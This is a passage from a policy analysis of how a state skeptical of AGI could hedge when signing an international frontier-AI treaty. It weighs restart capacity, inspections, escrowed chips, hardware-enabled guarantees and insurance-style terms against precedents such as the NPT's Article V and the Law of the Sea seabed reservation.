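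A shorter restart time also makes cheating more attractive to the skeptic. If its partner would notice the cheating and start its own work five months after the cheating began, a skeptic that needed 12 months to restart would start seven months after the partner, while one that needed three months would start two months before it. The convinced state can't tell from the hardware whether the skeptic is keeping the ability to catch up or preparing to cheat. Jane Vaynman and Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

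If both states can restart equally fast, a cheater's head start is only the time inspectors take to notice the cheating, whether a restart takes three months or nine. The parties could therefore slow both restarts equally without giving either an advantage, which would leave more time to check whether an alarm was false. The economist Thomas Schelling raised the danger of false alarms in 2009 when writing about a world without nuclear weapons, where he expected a dozen countries to keep hair-trigger plans to rebuild them. But a slower restart would hurt a skeptical state that left the agreement because its rival had reached AGI within the rules.

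Negotiators have several ways to make latent capacity less alarming, and none solves the problem.

**Declared sites.** Each state lists its large data centers, and leaving one off the list is itself a violation. Inspectors therefore don't have to guess what an undeclared site is for, but they still have to check what the declared ones are running. Listing sites also gives up the protection of concealment, which Mueller, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, includes among the ways to discourage attacks on AI facilities.

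**Equal allowances.** An agreement might allow both states the same number of chips and the same size of research group. The leader could still restart frontier development faster if it has better methods, and a skeptical government might not use all of its allowance. Equal limits would then favor the state that expects AGI, as an equal right to build aircraft carriers would have favored a navy that believed in them.

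**Monitored storage.** Inspectors seal chips in warehouses and install cameras, so that removing the chips triggers a warning. But a warning may not lead anyone to act. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals on its nuclear facilities, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and other governments knew at once but didn't stop it. Stored chips also earn nothing while they go out of date. Keeping them abroad as a pledge would make them harder to seize, but also harder for an honest owner to get back.

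Of the three, declared sites that do civilian work probably suit a skeptic best, because customers pay for the chips. The skeptic should accept intrusive inspection in return, since it needs the same access to its partner's data centers. Researchers are harder to cover, because inspectors can't seal off what a person knows. A rule that broke up research groups would destroy what the skeptic would need longest to replace once it had hardware.

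### Riding out a rival's AGI

A state can also prepare to withstand a rival's AGI without building its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose this kind of hedge for the United States, inspired by developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these change. The aim is to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win or slow it.

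Other RAND work suggests what this would involve. Participants in the crisis exercises reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all in place before the crisis. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) describes a report that favors large numbers of weapons, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, which lets junior officers act on their own within a commander's intent. Cutting communications is less likely to paralyze a force organized this way.

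For a state far behind, these measures are probably worth more than a restart capacity. In the earlier estimates, a nuclear state facing a rival with AGI had a 27 percent chance of conventional and cyber inferiority, which counted as a loss of 25 points. If countermeasures prevented half of those cases and left the state with only weaker bargaining power instead, they would reduce its expected loss by about two points. With victory worth 40 points and defeat a loss of 15, a restart capacity would have to raise the state's chance of winning by nearly four percentage points to match that. A state seven months behind might manage this if its rival kept to today's pace, but a state three years behind an accelerating rival almost certainly would not.

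This comparison slightly understates the value of the restart capacity, which would also give the state better models for its own defense. Countermeasures also do little about slower growth or a loss of bargaining power. They work best against attacks that planners can foresee, so even a state that gives up on catching up needs evaluators who know what the newest models can do.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) is more hopeful about coming second. Jackson expects frequent accidents to reduce the benefits of using AI, so a country that reached advanced AI later but handled accidents better could gain more over time. This is plausible if the benefits arrive gradually, as a skeptic who expects slow diffusion already believes. But handling accidents better would help little if the leader can use its first year with AGI to disarm or coerce everyone else.

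Resilience also fits better with a treaty. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threatening to attack a rival's AI projects. A partner has little reason to fear backup power stations and patched networks, because they don't shorten anyone's path to AGI. It would have more reason to fear countermeasures that can disable its own forces.

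### Paying for a hedge that nobody expects to use

A skeptical government may accept this argument and still not pay for latent capacity. Suppose the capacity would halve the regret of signing if AGI proves decisive, from eight points to four. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of that outcome should value the capacity at 0.4 points, or 40 percent of the one-point gain it expects from the treaty if AGI proves unimportant. One that sees a 2 percent chance should pay only a fifth as much. Both are acting reasonably given their beliefs, but the second will have a much smaller reserve if AGI does prove decisive. Since a state can restart only when its slowest asset is ready, a fifth of the money could buy much less than a fifth of the protection.

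A law can protect the budget better than a minister's promise can. When the Senate debated a complete test ban in 1999, Senator Joseph Biden argued that safeguards written into the resolution of ratification would bind future presidents, while a president's policy statement would not. The Senate rejected the treaty, so nobody tested the idea. Even a condition that bound presidents might not have saved the readiness to resume atmospheric tests, because Congress itself ended it.

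Regular outside reviews would help too. The chiefs' reports on the 1963 safeguards gave them a chance to ask for more laboratory funding. But after Ford lowered the standard for atmospheric readiness, "adequate" meant a lower level of readiness than it had in 1965. A review of AI capacity should therefore report a number, such as how many months the state would need to train a model at the rival's current level, and a yearly exercise should check that number.

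Spending is easiest to defend when it buys things a skeptic wants anyway. Banks need secure networks, regulators need people who can test AI products, and universities need computing power. A government that will pay for little else should fund evaluators and a small research group, and leave the chips and data centers to companies that have customers for them.

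## Insurance-style terms and whether they would pay out

A government that won't pay to keep its own capacity can ask its partner to cover the loss instead. Under an insurance-style term, the skeptical state gives something up now, usually its right to build frontier AI, and its partner compensates it only if AGI proves decisive. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) found, in case studies of past security agreements, that offering benefits to attract members is common. But this benefit comes due only when the partner may already have become much stronger.

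Different beliefs about AGI make the insurance hard to price. Suppose the skeptic puts the probability of decisive AGI at 10 percent and the convinced state puts it at 60 percent. A promise to pay the skeptic 15 points if AGI proves decisive is worth 1.5 points to the skeptic, but the convinced state expects it to cost 9. On expected value alone, both would prefer the opposite trade, in which the skeptic gives up any claim on AGI for a larger payment today. The skeptic has reason to want the insurance only if it is risk-averse or unsure of its forecast.

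A convinced state that readily offers generous cover may therefore not intend to pay, or it may expect to be rich enough to pay easily. If a benefit worth 15 points to the skeptic would cost a state with AGI only 2.5 points, the expected cost falls to 1.5 and the two states can agree. Such a low cost is plausible for medicines and AI services, but much less so for advanced chips or military restraint.

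### When the insurer has the upper hand

A court can force an insurance company to pay a claim after a house fire, and the fire doesn't weaken the court's power over the company. But AGI could make the insuring state too powerful for anyone to force it to pay, and the state would also need its partner's goodwill less.

In the decision table, a signatory loses 20 points if its rival builds a controllable AGI. Suppose the treaty promises cover worth 15 points. If the chance of a payout is 90 percent, the cover is worth 13.5 points on average, which leaves an expected loss of 6.5. If AGI cuts that chance to 20 percent, the cover is worth 3 points and the expected loss is 17.

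That difference can reverse the decision. The state loses 12 points by refusing in the same world, so with the reliable promise it would do better to sign even if it knew AGI was coming. With the unreliable one, the regret of signing falls only from 8 to 5, and the state should refuse if it puts the probability of decisive AGI above about 17 percent. The promise has to be at least 53 percent reliable to remove the regret. A partner's good record doesn't show which figure to use, because the partner built that record while other states could still punish it.

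Nobody has a good answer to this problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) treats it as a central challenge for agreements to share benefits and protect sovereignty. Its example is a Chinese promise to let Western states develop their own systems if China wins the AI race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question what recourse anyone would have against a party with sole control of AI development.

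A windfall clause would require the winner of the race to split its gains with the loser. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) notes that such a clause needs an enforcer and that no global sovereign exists to act as one. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that arranges cooperation between laboratories, charges a fee for safety research, and excludes anyone who cheats from later deals. The threat of exclusion might work during the race, but a laboratory that had already won would have little use for later deals.

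### Five kinds of cover

| Term | Trigger | Payout | Payer | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | The rival deploys AI above an agreed level | Use of that AI at a set price | The rival's developers | Threat of retaliation, or locked chips |
| Revenue share | AI profits pass an agreed level | A percentage of the profits | The rival's companies or treasury | Audits, and courts in the rival's country |
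| Joint project | The project builds AGI | Profits, access and votes | All members | Votes, split keys and shutdown switches |
| Security guarantee | The rival gains a decisive advantage | Restraint, or protection from others | The rival | Reputation and the state's own forces |
| Assets held by a third party | The rival breaks a stated promise | The deposit | The rival, in advance | The holder seizes or releases the assets |

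Inspectors could confirm some of these triggers more easily than others, just as with triggers for leaving a treaty.

**Access.** Guaranteed access is meant to protect a state if companies refuse to sell to it. A skeptic may see no need for this, since companies want customers, and *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that markets have already spread some consumer AI very widely. Yet in January 2025, China was among the countries where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). The paper also warns that a leading state could withdraw benefits that others had planned around, leaving them more dependent than before.

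The form of access matters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led allied project, distinguishes between letting partners use a model over the internet and licensing entities in partner countries to hold its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The owner can cut off internet access in seconds. It can't easily recall weights, though it can withhold the next model. But it has more reason to refuse to share weights, because the recipient could misuse or build on them. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing AI technology makes a race more likely by giving the laggard a better chance of winning.

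Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as inducements to join their proposed ban on superintelligence. A skeptical state could start using the infrastructure as soon as it joined, which makes that access worth more than insurance that might pay out later.

Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients of shared revenue can spend it on whatever they need most. They also argue that a credible promise to share AI's benefits makes losing the race less damaging, so a state might gain more by accepting the promise than by racing. Such a promise is hard to make credible because the rival's own companies or treasury would have to send the money.

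A skeptical state could itself collect some of the revenue from AI by taxing domestic sales. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxes on the use of AI so that countries without AI companies or advanced chips can share in the income. The rival could stop selling there, but it would lose the market.

A state can also hold the claim in advance by buying shares in AI companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop AGI with wide international shareholding and protection against expropriation. A reply in the online discussion of the paper suggests that governments could buy the shares through pension and sovereign wealth funds. Nobody would have to certify that AGI had arrived, because the share price would rise if investors expected large profits from it. If the shares would rise tenfold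 with decisive AGI and lose half their value otherwise, buying them would be profitable on average if the probability of decisive AGI exceeded about 5 percent.

But the country where the companies are based can tax, freeze or confiscate the shares. Another reply in the same discussion accepts higher taxes on very large gains but says that rates approaching 100 percent would be incompatible with the model. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves. The freeze showed that a state can own an asset abroad and be unable to use it in a conflict.

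**Joint projects.** A state that helps to build AGI might not need to ask for a share afterward. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for joint laboratories and treats them as an incentive to sign an agreement. The most detailed recent design is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan from the research group Forethought. It is modeled on Intelsat, the organization founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought examined that model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

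Under the plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the project, eight other founding members would hold 15 percent between them, and other investors could buy 23 percent. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they trained no model above 10²⁷ calculations without permission. They would get restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the remaining 10 percent of the equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population.

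That share is small for a large skeptical state. If every country qualified, China would get just under 0.9 percent. If profits were $10 trillion a year, China would receive about $90 billion, less than half a percent of its present economy. China could join and buy more, but the plan doesn't make it a founding member.

The voting rules also protect the strongest member. Major decisions, including enforcement and whether a country is in good standing, need two-thirds of the vote. With 52 percent, the United States could block any of them alone, even a decision to enforce the treaty against itself. The arrangement is also interim, and members might not settle the final one until five years after AGI, when a weak member would have the least bargaining power.

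Forethought adds safeguards that don't depend on a vote. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, every founding member could shut the data centers down, and nobody could decrypt the stored model unless two-thirds of them agreed. These safeguards are the strongest part of the plan, but they are better at stopping the United States from taking everything than at giving anyone else a share. Because the project has to decrypt a model to run it, a government that seized a working data center might get the model without the other members' keys.

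Britain's experience with the atomic bomb suggests that a junior partner can keep what its own scientists learn, even if the agreement to collaborate fails. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full atomic collaboration after the war. In 1946 Congress, few of whose members knew about the agreement, passed a law that ended most of it. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. It succeeded partly because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home what they had learned. A skeptical state that joins an AGI project should probably care more about having its own researchers in the laboratory than about a seat on the board.

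### Why promises of restraint reassure so little

No payment makes up for losing the power to choose one's own government. In the earlier estimates, a non-nuclear state's expected loss from a rival's AGI was 24 points, 16 of which came from the possible loss of sovereignty. Money or access could cover at most the other 8. A nuclear state's expected loss was 15 points, and money or access could cover about 12. The non-nuclear state, which needs insurance most, therefore depends mainly on a security guarantee.

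*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, is the most thorough study of whether such a guarantee could be credible. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. The aim is to keep a frightened adversary from starting a war to stop American AI development.

Patell and Guest return to two problems throughout their analysis. A penalty that would deter the United States today may seem trivial once AI has multiplied its wealth and power, which they call the power shift problem. American leaders may also be replaced, or become more aggressive as dominance becomes achievable, which they call the type shift problem.

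Sunk costs, such as a fortune spent on a gesture of peace, don't solve either problem. The money is gone whatever the state does later, so spending it doesn't change what the state will want to do once it has AGI. Nor does the gesture show that the state is peaceful, because an aggressive state gains even more from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready, so it will pay too. Costs that come in regular installments, such as the upkeep of a base, fail for the same reason.

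Reputation is somewhat better because a state loses it only by breaking its word. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. If it would gain 80 points from dominance and lose 15 from a ruined reputation, it breaks the promise. Voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country gains from it, and foreign governments can't do much to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest still count some loss, since a country might prefer prosperity and respect to ruling by force, but they doubt that it would be enough by itself.

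Changes of leadership weaken even a sincere promise. In the model, the weaker state holds back from a preventive war only if the chance that its rival turns aggressive is no higher than its losses from that war divided by its losses from being subjugated. If war means a loss of 20 and subjugation a loss of 80, the limit is 25 percent. The chance could easily exceed that over a treaty meant to last through several presidencies.

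Patell and Guest are more hopeful about an adversary that still doubts the danger. Several weak measures together might reassure such a state, and they might only need to last until it caught up. But the state would stop doubting the danger just when it needed the guarantee.

Ukraine's experience is a warning that promises made to a state that gives up weapons may not protect it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, though, so it may have given up less than it seems.

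Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare a promise to respect other states' sovereignty with an arrangement that keeps AI capabilities roughly balanced. A leading state would much prefer to give the promise. But a lagging state that accepts it may be far behind by the time someone invents a new weapon that the promise doesn't cover. Aarne and Petrie think the lagging state may do better to use its existing military and economic leverage early to demand a balance.

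### Escrow and chips housed abroad

Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its commitments. Escrow doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the United States, and in principle the parties can make the deposit as large as necessary. Patell and Guest still consider the idea speculative and think Washington is very unlikely to agree to it today. They identify three difficulties.

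The parties have to decide when the United States gets its deposit back. If they set a date, an aggressive government can wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that the owner can keep using. The United States could house many AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. Another option is to return the deposit a fixed time after the United States reaches a set level of AI capability, which would give its rivals that long to catch up or negotiate.

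Setting the amount is harder. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive state may be too large for any government to accept, and economic growth from AI could make it trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artifacts.

The United States might also use its new power to take the deposit back. The host could guard against this by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone, so the attacker would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time. That is harder than attacking the victim alone, though perhaps not for a state with a decisive advantage.

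A skeptical state that wants compensation needs somewhat different terms from one that wants to deter an attack. A deposit of chips works as a deterrent only if it is worth more to the rival than what the rival would gain by breaking its word. For compensation, the deposit only has to cover the skeptic's losses, but the skeptic has to receive it. Destroying the chips would punish the rival but leave the skeptic with nothing, so the treaty should let the host transfer control of them to the skeptic, and destroy them only if the host is about to lose them.

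Because chips lose value quickly, the treaty should set the deposit as a share of the rival's total computing power, say 10 percent, and require the rival to top it up. The skeptic also has to choose the host carefully. A country that relies on the rival for its defense may not dare to seize the chips, and one that relies on the skeptic may seize them too soon.

An automatic penalty would spare the host that decision. Patell and Guest describe mechanisms that lock or degrade a state's key assets when evidence shows that it has struck first. Their closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused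 to recognize them. An automatic rule can avoid a vote, but other states still have to carry out the penalty. A mechanism built into machines would avoid that problem, but a false alarm could then do great damage.

### Guarantees built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie describe one possible mechanism, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. This is a processor attached to an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, that checks or restricts what the chip does. It could make guaranteed access much harder to withdraw. The rival would place a copy of its model on protected chips in the skeptic's territory. The skeptic could use the model privately and the rival couldn't take it back, but the skeptic couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards.

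The chips could also give each side a veto. If every chip needed a license that the other side had to renew, either state could shut down much of the other's AI. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use this power rarely, but they expect a lagging state to threaten to use it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. In another version, the chips accept new rules only if all or most of the parties sign them digitally, so no government can cancel the agreement by itself. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones, but the others would have time to react.

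Nobody can rely on this technology yet. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might still take "several years" to develop, and rival states would then have to agree on a design that neither could secretly control. A rule that blocks a model until its owner has shared it would be especially difficult without a trusted third party.

The standard is hard to meet through inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand, which gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. A single compromised chip may be enough to leak a powerful model, and the chance of catching it is one in a thousand. Locks that depend on digital signatures could also fail, because they are only as secure as the mathematics behind the signatures, and Anthropic and OpenAI recently found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Designers could use the newer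 post-quantum standards, but a state with AGI might find weaknesses in those too.

### The promise of peaceful nuclear explosions

States have tried to insure latecomers before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosions. A country that gave up nuclear weapons would have to give up this tool too, because the same devices could destroy a city. In Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members therefore undertook to make any benefits of peaceful explosions available to non-nuclear states without discrimination, charging as little as possible for the devices and nothing for research and development. They left the details to a later international agreement.

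The benefits never appeared. The American program, Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. One dug a crater almost 400 meters wide in the Nevada desert but spread radioactive fallout across several states. Others released natural gas that was too radioactive to sell. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 explosions, for seismic surveys and jobs such as sealing burning gas wells, and stopped in 1988. The members never concluded the agreement that Article V called for. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not taken effect, would also ban peaceful nuclear explosions.

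The non-nuclear states lost nothing, because the doubters were right about this technology. The nuclear states never had to hand over anything valuable, so the case is no evidence that they would have. An AGI clause would likewise require little of the convinced state if AGI fell short of expectations.

Article V's exclusion of research costs from the price is still a good rule to copy, since a rival could otherwise make access unaffordable by charging for every failed experiment. But Article V covered only one use of nuclear technology. A treaty that guaranteed access to a particular kind of AI model could miss whatever turned out to matter, so a skeptical state should define the benefit by what the AI can do. It should also settle the details before signing, while it can still withhold its agreement.

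### The reserved half of the seabed

The negotiators of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention tried a different approach. Metal-rich lumps of rock called nodules lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, and only a few industrialized countries had the technology to collect them. Developing countries feared that others would take the best sites before they could compete.

Under the convention, a miner from an industrialized country asks the International Seabed Authority for an area large enough for two mines. The applicant divides it into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data. The Authority then chooses one part and reserves it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant doesn't know which part it will keep, so it has little reason to make one worse than the other. An applicant that hid some of its data might still trick the Authority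 into choosing the less valuable part.

The convention also promised that miners would offer the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms and that member states would help finance its first mine. The United States objected to these and other seabed rules and refused to sign. In 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, governments revised the rules to win over the industrialized countries. They dropped the compulsory technology transfer and the duty to finance the mine but kept the reserved sites.

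Latecomers have used reserved areas. Nauru's contractor got exploration rights to one in the Pacific in 2011, and Tonga's followed in 2012. The reservation preserved an opportunity for both, but they depended on foreign companies for the money and expertise to use it, and the Authority had not approved any commercial mining by the end of 2025.

It also binds only the convention's members. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied to the US government for permission to mine in the same region without the Authority's consent. A reserved seabed site is safer than a promise of technology, but less safe than an asset that the latecomer or a trusted holder physically controls.

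A frontier AI treaty could use the same method. Whenever the leader added computing power, it might have to offer two equal lots of chips and let the skeptic choose one to rent or buy. This would discourage the leader from passing on defective chips, though not from hiding a flaw that only it knew how to exploit. The allocation would have to be repeated every year because chips, unlike seabed nodules, can't be held in reserve for long.

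### Which terms would survive a large shift in power

The estimates below are rough judgments. A modest shift leaves the rival ahead but still dependent on trade and wary of retaliation, while a large shift gives it close to a decisive advantage. The last column multiplies 15 points of cover by its reliability after a large shift.

| Term | Reliability after a modest shift | Reliability after a large shift | Value of 15 points of cover |
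|---|---|---|---|
| Assets the state already holds at home | 95% | 85% | 12.8 |
| Access on locked chips at home, once the technology exists | 85% | 50% | 7.5 |
| Assets held by a third party | 85% | 40% | 6 |
| Joint project with split keys and the state's own staff | 75% | 30% | 4.5 |
| Promised access | 80% | 20% | 3 |
| Promised share of revenue | 75% | 15% | 2.3 |
| Promise of restraint | 70% | 10% | 1.5 |

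A promise of access is more likely to be kept than a promise of revenue because a state with AGI might still want foreign customers, if only to keep them dependent. The promise of restraint is the least likely to be kept because the rival would gain the most by breaking it. A secure nuclear arsenal would make that promise more reliable, but most of the protection would then come from the arsenal.

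The terms differ much less after a modest shift, so a state that expects one can reasonably accept promises. A state that fears a large shift should settle for a smaller payment that it can hold. On these figures, about 3.5 points in hand or 7.5 in escrow are worth as much as 15 points of promised access. The convinced state is also far more likely to agree to the smaller sums.

The skeptic can reduce its risk further by giving up its options in stages. Suppose its partner delivers chips once a year, and the skeptic commits to another year of restraint only after each delivery. If the deliveries stop, the skeptic has lost at most a year, and it has learned that its partner no longer thinks it needs the treaty.
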